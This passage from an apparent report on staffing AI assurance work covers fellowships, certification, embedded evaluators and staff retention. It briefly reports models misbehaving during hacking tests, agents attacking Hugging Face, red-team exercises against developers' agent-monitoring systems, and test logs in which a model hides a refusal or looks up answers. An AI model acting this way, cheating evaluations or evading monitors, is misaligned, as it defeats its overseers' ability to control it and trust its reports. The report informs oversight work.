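Planned tests can also miss problems that accidents later reveal. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour "low" for Mythos 5.1, up from "very low", because it was less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during hacking tests. A larger staff might have thought to test for such behaviour earlier, but would still have had trouble judging from a few incidents under unusual conditions how the model would behave in ordinary use.

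The limits of current evaluations make experienced people more important until researchers find better methods. Anthropic expects that evaluations may have to depend more on expert judgement as benchmarks stop being informative. When a measurement is weak, the reviewer has more to decide, and two reviewers who disagree may have no further test to show which of them is right.

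## Hiring and training more assurance engineers

Almost every proposal for producing more people with this kind of judgement takes up the time of those who already have it. Even a scheme that costs little money can significantly reduce the time a team with three senior engineers has for assessing models, if those engineers have to teach and examine newcomers.

### Fellowships for people new to the field

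The Anthropic Fellows Program pays engineers and researchers to spend four months on a safety research project with a mentor from the company. Fellows don't need a doctorate or any experience with machine learning. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35 percent of fellows in past cohorts went on to work full time on AI safety at the company. It says it has also helped many others into full-time safety work elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

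Some of the projects are close to assurance work. Fellows produced TASTE, the benchmark of judgement about research proposals. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few attacks, and Anthropic made it a key part of its safeguards. But the company wants fellows to produce something public, such as a paper, and an engineer who spends a month checking a test network may have nothing to publish.

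Fellows also see little of how a developer works internally. At Anthropic they mostly use open models and public interfaces, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that fellows in OpenAI's program, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, get mentoring from staff but no access to internal systems. Fellows can still learn to design a test and read its logs, which is much of what METR and AISI need, but this prepares them poorly for work on a developer's production safeguards.

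Anthropic pays fellows in the United States $3,850 a week and gives them about $15,000 a month for computing, so each costs about $125,000. If 35 percent join the company, it spends about $360,000 per recruit, roughly what METR pays an engineer for a year. Anthropic doesn't say how much time the mentors spend. If mentoring takes as much senior time as in the earlier example, 11 weeks per junior per year, each fellow would take nearly four weeks and each recruit more than ten. These figures overstate the money and time spent on recruiting, because fellows also do useful research and some find safety jobs elsewhere, but the recruits are still juniors who need supervision.

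A small organisation can hire a good part of its staff through mentorship programmes. When OpenAI announced a residency some years ago, it said that its earlier programmes had led to more than 20 full-time hires in three years, who made up one in six of its technical staff at the time. If METR hired 20 people this way, it would grow by more than half, but its researchers would have to mentor them while carrying out assessments.

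### Residencies for people with experience elsewhere

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic invited applications to its Residency, which aims to attract more senior people who have led ambitious technical work, such as professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and staff-level engineers. Residents can come for six weeks, three months or six months, and don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic pays them $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or $175,000 to $250,000 for six months. Each resident gets a mentor, regular one-to-one guidance and time for private study.

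Applications closed on November 22, so there are no results yet. The aim is for every resident to be able to continue in full-time AI research, at Anthropic or elsewhere, though this may not be in assurance. One possible mentor, Evan Hubinger, leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which criticised Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. A resident on that team might well learn to review evidence, but another could spend six months on a research problem without seeing a release assessment.

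The Residency addresses the shortage of seniors by taking people who already know how to lead technical work and teaching them about AI. It also takes a lot of senior time, because each resident has their own mentor. The earlier formula for the growth of the senior group, *jp*/*T* − *q*, shows when this is worthwhile. With one resident per senior, half of the residents qualifying and 20 percent of seniors leaving each year, the group would grow by 80 percent a year if residents needed six months in total, 30 percent if they needed a year and 5 percent if they needed two. The 30 percent figure matches the earlier example with juniors. Anthropic's first residents will provide some of the first evidence on which of these times is closest, if the company publishes what happens to them.

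MATS offers a longer residency of 6 to 24 months. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). MATS names safety cases, evaluations and AI assurance among the areas it most wants to support. Applicants whose best work is confidential can have referees vouch for it. This should help someone who has spent a career on military aircraft or nuclear plants and can't show the results.

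MATS expects residents to work quite independently, which saves senior staff time but makes it easier for a newcomer to spend a year on the wrong problem. Each applicant must submit a plan for their own project. A good test engineer from another industry may have no such plan and just want a job testing models. In the earlier calculation, about 29 experienced recruits a year were enough to meet a demand that doubled annually. MATS has almost exactly that many places, but its residents will also work on AI strategy, alignment and founding new organisations. This autumn's applicants will start in early 2027.

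### Longer assessments or shorter trials

Even a good programme helps little if employers can't tell which of its graduates can work alone. Some employers that MATS Research interviewed wanted to watch candidates for longer, because three months was often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four to five times as many candidates. Candidates would finish much less research in that time, so the organisation would get little from a trial apart from a hiring decision.

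Cutting the time from twelve weeks to four only triples the number of candidates supervisors can see. To see four or five times as many, they would presumably have to watch more people at once, and would know each of them less well.

An invented example shows the tradeoff between assessing candidates accurately and assessing more of them. Suppose an employer has twelve places of twelve weeks each, and one candidate in five can work independently. A twelve-week assessment passes 90 percent of the independent candidates and 10 percent of the others. A four-week trial passes 75 percent of the independent candidates and 25 percent of the others, but lets the employer assess 4.5 times as many people.

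| How the employer uses its places | Candidates seen | Independent candidates who pass | Other candidates who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve-week assessments only | 12 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Four-week trials only | 54 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| Half for trials, then half for longer assessments of people who passed | 27 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

With trials alone, the employer finds nearly four times as many good people, but more than half of those who pass will need supervision it may not have. If it combines trials with long assessments, it finds about as many good people as with long assessments alone and makes a third as many mistakes, assuming mistakes in the two stages are unrelated. An employer with supervisors to spare could reasonably choose trials alone. METR and AISI would probably do better with the combination.

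A four-week trial or a twelve-week assessment is hard for someone who already has a job. An engineer at an aircraft maker could use up a year's holiday on the trial and would probably have to resign for the assessment.

MATS also recommends that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references are of little use because all professors praise their students. This proposal would take the least work of any. If each evaluation took two hours, the 120 fellows of summer 2026 would have taken their mentors 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's time. Employers would also learn something new from the evaluations, because applications explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' ratings. Mentors might rate more generously once a job depended on the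 evaluation, though MATS could check for this by comparing the ratings with how fellows did later. A career changer who has never had a mentor in the field would have no evaluation.

For technical candidates, MATS suggests that fellows practice submitting changes to large, shared codebases. This would fill part of the gap that the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI leave, but an experienced engineer has to review the changes. If developers won't open their own code, fellows could work on tools such as Petri, an open-source auditing tool that came out of the Anthropic fellowship. All these ideas came from interviews in late 2025, and MATS reports no results for any of them.

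Anthropic plans to use real projects to train engineers in much larger numbers, though for deployment rather than assurance. In *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026), it announced $100 million to train 10,000 people by the end of 2027 to deploy Claude inside large companies. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers*, trainees take a course lasting several days and a graded practical exam. They then spend 12 weeks leading a deployment at their own company, with help from Anthropic's engineers, before a final assessment.

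That comes to $10,000 per trainee, less than a tenth of the cost of a fellow, mostly because trainees already have jobs. An academy for assurance would be harder to run because there are only a few frontier models to assess, whereas thousands of companies want to deploy Claude. Trainees could instead repeat a finished assessment from its logs and compare their conclusions with the original team's. A developer would have to release the logs, but its senior staff wouldn't have to find a new project for every trainee.

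### What career changers ran into

A set of interviews from 2026 gives some idea of the obstacles experienced people face when they try to enter AI safety. The interviewers spoke with 18 professionals making a serious effort to move into the field and 7 leaders and recruiters already in it. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, government, law and healthcare. Most had come forward in response to an earlier article by the same interviewers, so frustrated people may have been more likely to take part. Their jobs ranged well beyond engineering, but a safety engineer from another industry would probably face many of the same obstacles.

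One problem was the length of the hiring process. A senior professional went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Others found that the interviewers were still learning how to assess people from outside research.

Employers and candidates also misread each other. Five people on the hiring side described questions that tested how well candidates knew the AI safety community, such as which events they had attended and which terms they used. Three organisations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Responding to the interviews, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI work, an objection that nuclear inspectors could also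 face.

Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort. Many candidates got little or no feedback, so they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had just described it badly.

The employers had reasons to be cautious. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Some candidates with impressive careers did badly in work trials, while one with a less obvious background did very well. But a hiring manager reported finding at least 20 candidates in each round who looked ready to go further, and posts in the field still stayed open for months. This suggests some employers are rejecting people who could do the work. The interviewers didn't separate professionals who had found jobs from those still looking, so their results don't give a success rate.

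Three people won a grant or paid fellowship that covered the move, though one person who made the change found the grants hard to understand from outside. Five others gave up applying and started their own projects, which may be useful but don't fill a vacancy at METR. One organisation has tried grouping rejected candidates by the stage they reached and sending feedback to each group, which takes much less time than writing to each person.

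One interviewee proposed copying the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates from any field took a single national assessment, and those who passed could apply to any federal agency for a two-year paid position. METR, AISI and the developers could all accept the same practical test. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they use 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, and only one of them gets the job. With a shared test, ten employers could use the results of the same 2,000 hours. Senior staff would have to agree on the test and keep writing new versions, but they already write separate tests for each employer.

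### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government is trying to find a way to recognise skills across the AI assurance sector. In its September 2025 roadmap, it compared three options: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to start with individuals. The government worried that certifying a process could suggest agreement on methods where there was none, and would make the process harder to change as methods improved. General rules for accrediting firms would also be hard to write because the firms' services varied so much.

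It was cautious about certifying people too. It thought that setting up a regulated professional body straight away might be premature, so it planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a competence framework and a list of the information that assurance providers need from their customers. Certification or registration would follow, perhaps starting with auditors. Research with the Alan Turing Institute had found that firms trained their own AI auditors because outside courses were expensive and often of little practical use.

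The minister for AI announced a consortium to do this work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads it, and Emma McGuigan is its chair. According to BCS, the other founding members include the national accreditation service, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In its first year the consortium is due to produce the code of ethics, a way to register people who follow it, the competence framework, and the requirements on access to information. It will also make recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should grow.

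By late September all three main documents were still in progress, and techUK's *One year on* described the sector as having no agreed competence framework and unclear career paths. The first year runs until mid-2027, so the consortium isn't late by its own schedule. But the first framework will come nearly two years after the roadmap, and certification will come after that.

It is doubtful how much the framework will help frontier developers. No frontier developer is a founding member of the consortium, and neither is AISI or METR, although techUK leads an industry group that advises it. The framework has to suit the whole sector, including people who check ordinary business software for bias. An employer like METR will learn little from a candidate's registration unless the framework has a separate part on testing frontier models, and METR and AISI would probably have to spend senior staff's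 time helping to write that part.

### Accrediting auditors of frontier models

Brundage and colleagues propose an auditing scheme specifically for frontier AI. Private auditors would examine confidential evidence about a developer's models, security and decision-making, and rate how much confidence their conclusions deserve on a four-level scale. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum. They say the companies with the most advanced models should soon reach the second, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

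An accreditation programme would certify auditors in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. A computer security expert could then qualify to check whether thieves could steal a model without also knowing how to judge a test of biological knowledge. This would ease the shortage, because a firm could assemble a team of specialists instead of looking for one person who can do everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms that lack enough expertise subcontract or form consortia. They also want a body that can revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies.

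One of their proposals would reduce the supply of engineers. It would protect independence by requiring a cooling-off period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. If 10 of a field's 100 senior engineers moved each year and each had to wait a year, about 10 would be waiting at any time. That would be a small loss in financial auditing, but a serious one for METR, which hopes to hire from the developers. Auditors could reduce the loss by letting recruits spend that year auditing companies other than their former employer.

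### When certification comes too early

One objection to both schemes is that nobody can certify skill in methods that are still changing. An examiner in 2024 might reasonably have asked candidates to run Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 neither was much use for testing the best models, so someone who had passed that exam could still have held the certificate while running outdated tests.

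A certification exam could test skills that stay useful for longer. Candidates could receive a set of logs containing a false pass, a hidden refusal and a case in which the model looked up the answer, and then explain what the score supports. Engineers needed those skills in 2024 and still do. Certificates could also expire after a year or two. These measures would keep certification current for log reading and spotting missing evidence, but would work less well in areas where experts still disagree. For example, a fair exam question on how to count cheating in METR's time horizons would have to give marks for the reasoning rather than the answer.

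The effect on supply depends mainly on whether the certificate is compulsory. A voluntary certificate can bring in people from other industries by letting them show what they know, but a compulsory one would stop some capable people from working until an examiner could see them, as happened to notified bodies in Europe. Regulators could avoid much of that delay by letting employers assess experienced recruits themselves and record the evidence, as nuclear licensees do. Even a voluntary scheme would take up auditors' time, which is already short, because only they are qualified to mark a frontier auditing exam.

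### Evaluators who work inside developers

Evaluators can also make better use of their existing staff by having them test developers' internal systems directly. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee. Both times the testers found several new weaknesses. The two exercises took nine person-weeks altogether, a small amount of senior staff time for such useful results, and let the three testers see systems that few outsiders see.

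On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about as much access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

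Six people are about 17 percent of the staff METR had in August. To do the same at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as well, METR would need 24 people, more than two-thirds of that staff. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit even one frontier developer. Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, but wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' abilities.

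Krell is probably right that six people will miss things, but each may get through more than an outside evaluator because they can look up answers that an outside team might spend weeks requesting. They will also learn how a developer works, which the fellowships don't teach, but they can pass on only part of it. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's November assessment by saying that the information could help other developers move faster, and the same reason would apply to much of what the six learn.

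Anthropic is also bringing in SecureBio and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs approval to publish. Faculty will help with evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture is large enough to supply many more people than METR, if its staff have the right skills. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's engineers are among the first trainees at Anthropic's academy for deploying Claude, so Accenture evidently expects to earn money from the models its subsidiary will test.

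### What money can buy

AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on October 24, 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. A researcher at the top of AISI's pay scale costs about £165,000 a year including pension, so £120 million would pay for about 730 such researchers for a year. AISI has about 100 employees. It will presumably spend much of the money on computing and outside contracts, but it is unlikely to run out of money for salaries before it runs out of candidates. The new lab may make hiring harder because it will want some of the same biosecurity experts.

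METR is in a similar position. It plans to spend its $71 million in commitments on work including risk assessments, studies of monitoring systems and investigations of AI incidents. That money can't give a junior engineer three years of experience by next summer. If METR and AISI both used their new funds to raise pay, they might mostly hire people from each other.

Money can still free senior staff for work that only they can do. Evaluators can pay programmers to time new tasks, hire more recruiters, and buy enough computing that nobody has to cut a test short. The UK's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund could have the same effect if it produces tools that save reviewers' time. Funders can also pay experienced people while they change fields. Salaries for MATS's 30 residents would total about $6.6 million a year at the middle of its pay range, less than a tenth of METR's new commitments.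 If even ten of them became senior assurance engineers, the money would probably be better spent this way than on bidding against other employers for people already in the field.

AISI can't even enter that auction unless the government changes its pay scale along with its budget.

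## Keeping experienced staff

An employer that can't outbid others for senior engineers can still try to keep the ones it has. This is worth a good deal of effort, because even an equally skilled replacement won't make up for everything lost when an engineer leaves.

When an experienced engineer leaves, the developer also loses knowledge of past failures. An engineer who once found that a badly configured router gave a model a head start will check the next network for the same fault, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A recruit from another company has seen different failures and may have signed an agreement not to discuss them.

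The loss of supervision is easier to estimate. In an earlier example, supervising one junior took 11 weeks of a senior engineer's 45-week year. Suppose a team has four seniors with three juniors each, so that every senior spends 33 weeks supervising and 12 on assessments. If one senior leaves and the others take over that senior's juniors, each has four juniors and one week left for assessments. The team's senior assessment time falls from 48 weeks a year to 3. In practice, managers would probably let the juniors work with less supervision, and more mistakes would get through.

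Executives are also more likely to listen to an engineer whose earlier warnings turned out to be right. A newcomer in their second month may see the same gap in the evidence as an experienced colleague but hesitate to delay a launch.

### How many people leave

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many of each company's recruits were still there after two years. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki compared the number of people each company hired with the number who left.

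| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each person who left (Zeki) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 |

If people leave at a steady rate, SignalFire's figures mean Anthropic lost about 11 percent of its recruits a year and OpenAI about 18 percent. Both rates are below the 20 percent in the more optimistic version of the earlier growth calculation. But the figures cover all kinds of staff, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* dates the hires to between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was a small company, so the figures show little about the thousands of people who joined later.

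Zeki's ratios are harder to interpret, because a company can have a high ratio just by hiring quickly. If staff numbers grow by a fraction *g* in a year and the company hires *R* people for each one who leaves, the number who leave is *g*/(*R* − 1) of the staff at the start of the year. Zeki puts yearly growth in these jobs at about 152 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI. Combined with the 2025 ratios, these rates imply that for every 100 staff at the start of the year, about 7 left Anthropic and 21 left OpenAI. The growth rates are averages over several years, so these estimates are rough, but they match SignalFire's finding that people leave OpenAI faster than Anthropic.

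DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the spring of 2023 and later fell to 2. Slower hiring or more departures could have caused the fall. In June 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, said it still won its "fair share of the top talent", according to Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*.

Neither set of figures separates safety staff from other employees. The closest figure for safety staff is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, that the company kept about 16 of its roughly 30 AGI safety staff through the upheavals of 2024. This is one person's estimate for one company in an unusually bad year.

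### The departures that became public

| Who | Work | What happened | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic | Resigned in February 2026 | Difficulty of making sure that principles guided the organisation's actions, and wider dangers to the world |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining research at Anthropic, and before that at OpenAI | Resigned on September 9, 2026 | An irresponsible race towards self-improving superintelligence |
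| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | Safety research at OpenAI | OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that it had dismissed them | OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information; they say it punished them for their safety work |

Nobody on this list appears to have spent most of their time testing models before release. Among those who resigned, Sharma came closest, having worked on safeguards, which assurance engineers test among other things. Scripps News reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI at about the same time over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which have little to do with assurance. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so Coxon's resignation did not directly reduce Anthropic's assurance staff.

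Korbak did assurance work for at least part of 2026. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Balesni also took part in the investigation and worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. It is less clear how much of Wang's work was assurance.

These cases can't show why assurance engineers usually leave, because newspapers report on people who publish resignation letters, and those people tend to have a complaint about their employer. At the departure rate in SignalFire's figures, about 13 of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic would leave in an ordinary year. Most would attract no attention, especially if they left for better pay or a shorter commute.

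### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also describes a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It has not said publicly what information was involved, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

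The researchers believe the stated reason was a pretext. In Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job, and thinks the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had similarly complained that Balesni had too much contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, and the three researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from shared material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute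 over AI risks*.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious violation that it can't describe without revealing the same information again, or it may have found a minor one and used it as a pretext to fire three inconvenient employees. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in 2024 the company dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* points out that Aschenbrenner says this was also a pretext. This history helps explain why many outsiders believed the three researchers, but it isn't evidence about what they did in 2026.

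The dismissals could reduce the quality of assessments whichever account is true. External evaluators depend on employees to mention problems the evaluators didn't know to ask about. An employee who saw OpenAI dismiss Korbak, METR's main technical contact, and doesn't know which rule he broke may decide to answer only what evaluators ask.

### Distrust and better offers

People who fear AI don't necessarily leave the companies that build it. On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. LBC reports that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence but was trying its best. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety lead, said commercial pressure was one reason developers kept going despite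 the danger. Both were still at the company when they said this.

Coxon shared their fear but thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals. Coxon's concern was that pressure to move fast might make teams skip steps in overseeing models. A single employer can do little about an objection to the whole industry's direction. Sharma's complaint about principles and actions is easier to address, because a company can change how it makes decisions.

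Staff also leave for better offers. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people had left for large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, though low morale and frustration with Google also contributed. They were talking about researchers and engineers in general. But an engineer who writes hard tests for models can often write tasks for training them too, so assurance teams probably have to compete for staff with the teams that make models more capable.

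Anthropic's high retention doesn't show that a company can keep people without matching rival offers. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's enormous pay packages, saying this would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues, and TechRepublic links the company's retention to its mission. But the retention rates, which SignalFire published in May 2025, cover people who had joined at least two years earlier, so they can't show how well Anthropic withstood Meta's offers that summer. The people who stayed were also not choosing the mission over money, because they held shares that were rising quickly in value.

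### Wealth from Anthropic's share listing

NPR reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each. But each of the seven co-founders holds more than $20 billion, so if the total includes them, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Early employees probably have much more than that and recent recruits much less.

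Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day. An employee with an average holding would raise between $1.7 million and $4.4 million before tax, or roughly three to nine years of METR's highest advertised salary. Some experienced engineers may retire early. Others may now be able to afford a job at METR or AISI, or be more willing to oppose a release because they no longer need their salary.

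The shares they still hold could have the opposite effect. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price would react if staff made decisions that were good for safety but bad for the business. If a delayed release lowered the price by 10 percent, an assurance engineer with $15 million in unsold shares would lose $1.5 million on paper, which gives the engineer a strong reason to hope that the evidence for the release is good enough.

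Before Anthropic's listing, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, August 2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that Amodei had expressed concern about new people joining for the money rather than the mission. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes a broader concern that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees who care about the mission. At the listing, Amodei said that the company's stronger finances only strengthened its resolve to do the right thing.

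Anthropic tries to detect such motives when it hires. One applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) about a question on how they would react if Anthropic gave up building advanced AI for safety reasons, leaving its shares worthless. An anonymous applicant who admitted they would be unhappy thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question is now public and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so the answers probably reveal little about who would stay after becoming rich.

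It is too early to know how many people will leave because of the listing. Anthropic could help answer this by publishing separate turnover figures for assurance staff, covering the periods before and after the dates when they can sell more shares.

### Where experienced people go

Many people who leave one developer join another. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Nolan. If an assurance engineer makes such a move, the field keeps their skills, but the engineer has to learn a new company's systems and their juniors lose a supervisor.

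When people move from a university, government body or external evaluator to a developer, they also leave fewer people outside the companies to check them. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) explain why they stayed at Stanford and the University of Texas while colleagues left. They worry that knowledge of the most advanced AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", where staff use models months ahead of those available to the public. Society could then lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

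The same facts are also a reason to join a developer. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that people who test dangerous capabilities and safeguards benefit greatly from direct access to frontier models and the computers that run them. Celia Ford reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Dean Ball, who left a White House role and later joined OpenAI, argued that decisions inside the companies will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. This is a good argument for an assurance engineer, because some of the evidence they need exists only inside the company.

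*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, by contrast, advises engineers never to work at a frontier developer. It argues that the companies mainly produce research that brings dangerous AI closer, whatever their interest in safety. This argument is most convincing for engineers who would improve the models. An engineer who finds a reason to delay a release slows the company down, although one whose tests only reassure customers may help it move faster.

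METR's employees inside Anthropic have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams but still work for METR. If other developers allow this, engineers will have less reason to give up their independence to get that access.

METR has also faced the complaint that it takes people from the small group already working on AI safety. Barnes replied that only two or three of METR's employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. A critic recognised about half of METR's staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Barnes acknowledged overstating the point at first, but said many of these people had been students, grantmakers or part-time contractors. By contrast, Barnes could name 30 people at Anthropic with several years of earlier experience in technical AI safety.

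Barnes and the critic were partly counting different things, since someone can spend years around a field without having a full-time job in it. But if Barnes is roughly right, METR has taken few full-time technical safety researchers from other organisations and has trained many of its own evaluators. That is to METR's credit, and it suggests that an organisation can build a strong evaluation team mostly from people new to the work.

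### What might persuade people to stay

Higher pay is the remedy employers already use most. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were trying to keep their best researchers with very high salaries and strict non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a set time. Such an agreement may benefit the company, but it keeps experienced people from working, as would the cooling-off period proposed for auditors.

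Vesting terms, which make employees wait before they own their shares, can also delay departures. At Anthropic, employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest. This did not stop Coxon from leaving after four months, though Coxon also had shares in OpenAI. A longer wait would keep more people, but it would also give them a reason to avoid disputes with management until their shares vested. Anthropic could instead let anyone who moves to an external evaluator sell all their vested shares immediately. This would not help Anthropic keep staff, but it would help evaluators hire people without a financial interest in the company they assess.

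A senior technical career path lets engineers earn more and gain influence without becoming managers. According to SignalFire (2026), the best-paid engineers at twelve large technology companies now earn at least as much as directors. About 9 percent of engineers at these companies leave each year, compared with about 13 percent of sales and design staff. Engineers may stay for other reasons, such as a poor job market, so their lower turnover is weak evidence that the career path keeps them. A SANS Institute survey of cybersecurity employers also suggests that career paths matter, since employers said that unclear ones made it harder to keep people.

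Assurance needs its own version of such a path. If a company promotes engineers for papers and new products, a reviewer who spends the year finding flaws in other people's evidence will have little that counts toward promotion. SignalFire also recommends pairing junior staff with senior engineers to review work that requires judgement. Promotion rules would have to reward senior engineers for that too, since otherwise they would have good reason to avoid it.

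Engineers who leave because the company ignores their findings need some authority over releases, and better pay and promotion won't satisfy them. Peter Wildeford has called for independent evaluators with real authority. The UK's nuclear rules go less far, requiring a company that intends to reject its safety committee's advice to give the regulator its reasons. Frontier AI has no equivalent regulator, but a developer could send the reasons to its board. No study shows that this would keep assurance engineers from leaving, but it would at least show them whether anyone had considered their objections.

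The board also has to be willing to support experienced staff. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors, but Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over delaying a model for more tests. thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees' special voting shares are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. This should help a little, because the employees with the most votes will have given up some of the money they could make from an early release.

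Staff who raise concerns also need protection. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI asked the company in their letter to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. A written rule would take little effort and would help honest employees avoid mistakes. OpenAI says it agreed with the letter's recommendations, but thezvi doubts that words alone will reassure staff and wants the company to make some sacrifice to show that it welcomes criticism.

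Even with a rule, people could still dispute whether someone had broken it. OpenAI could be required to give its evidence to an independent reviewer before dismissing a member of its safety staff. If the reviewer published only a conclusion, colleagues would know whether the violation was real, and OpenAI could keep its secrets. The American law passed after the 737 MAX crashes gives some support for going further. It protects employees who certify aircraft for the FAA from interference by managers, though its passage does not show that interference has decreased.

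Rotation, in which engineers take turns at different jobs, limits the damage when someone leaves, because a second person already knows the work. It might also relieve people who are tired of reading logs. But moving specialists away from work they value may lead them to leave. Nolan reports that DeepMind reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold2, its protein-folding system, in the year to July 2026, and that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left since writing it. Some probably left before the reassignments, and rivals were offering a lot of money. Still, an assurance team would do better to ask for volunteers and rotate people for a few months at a time.

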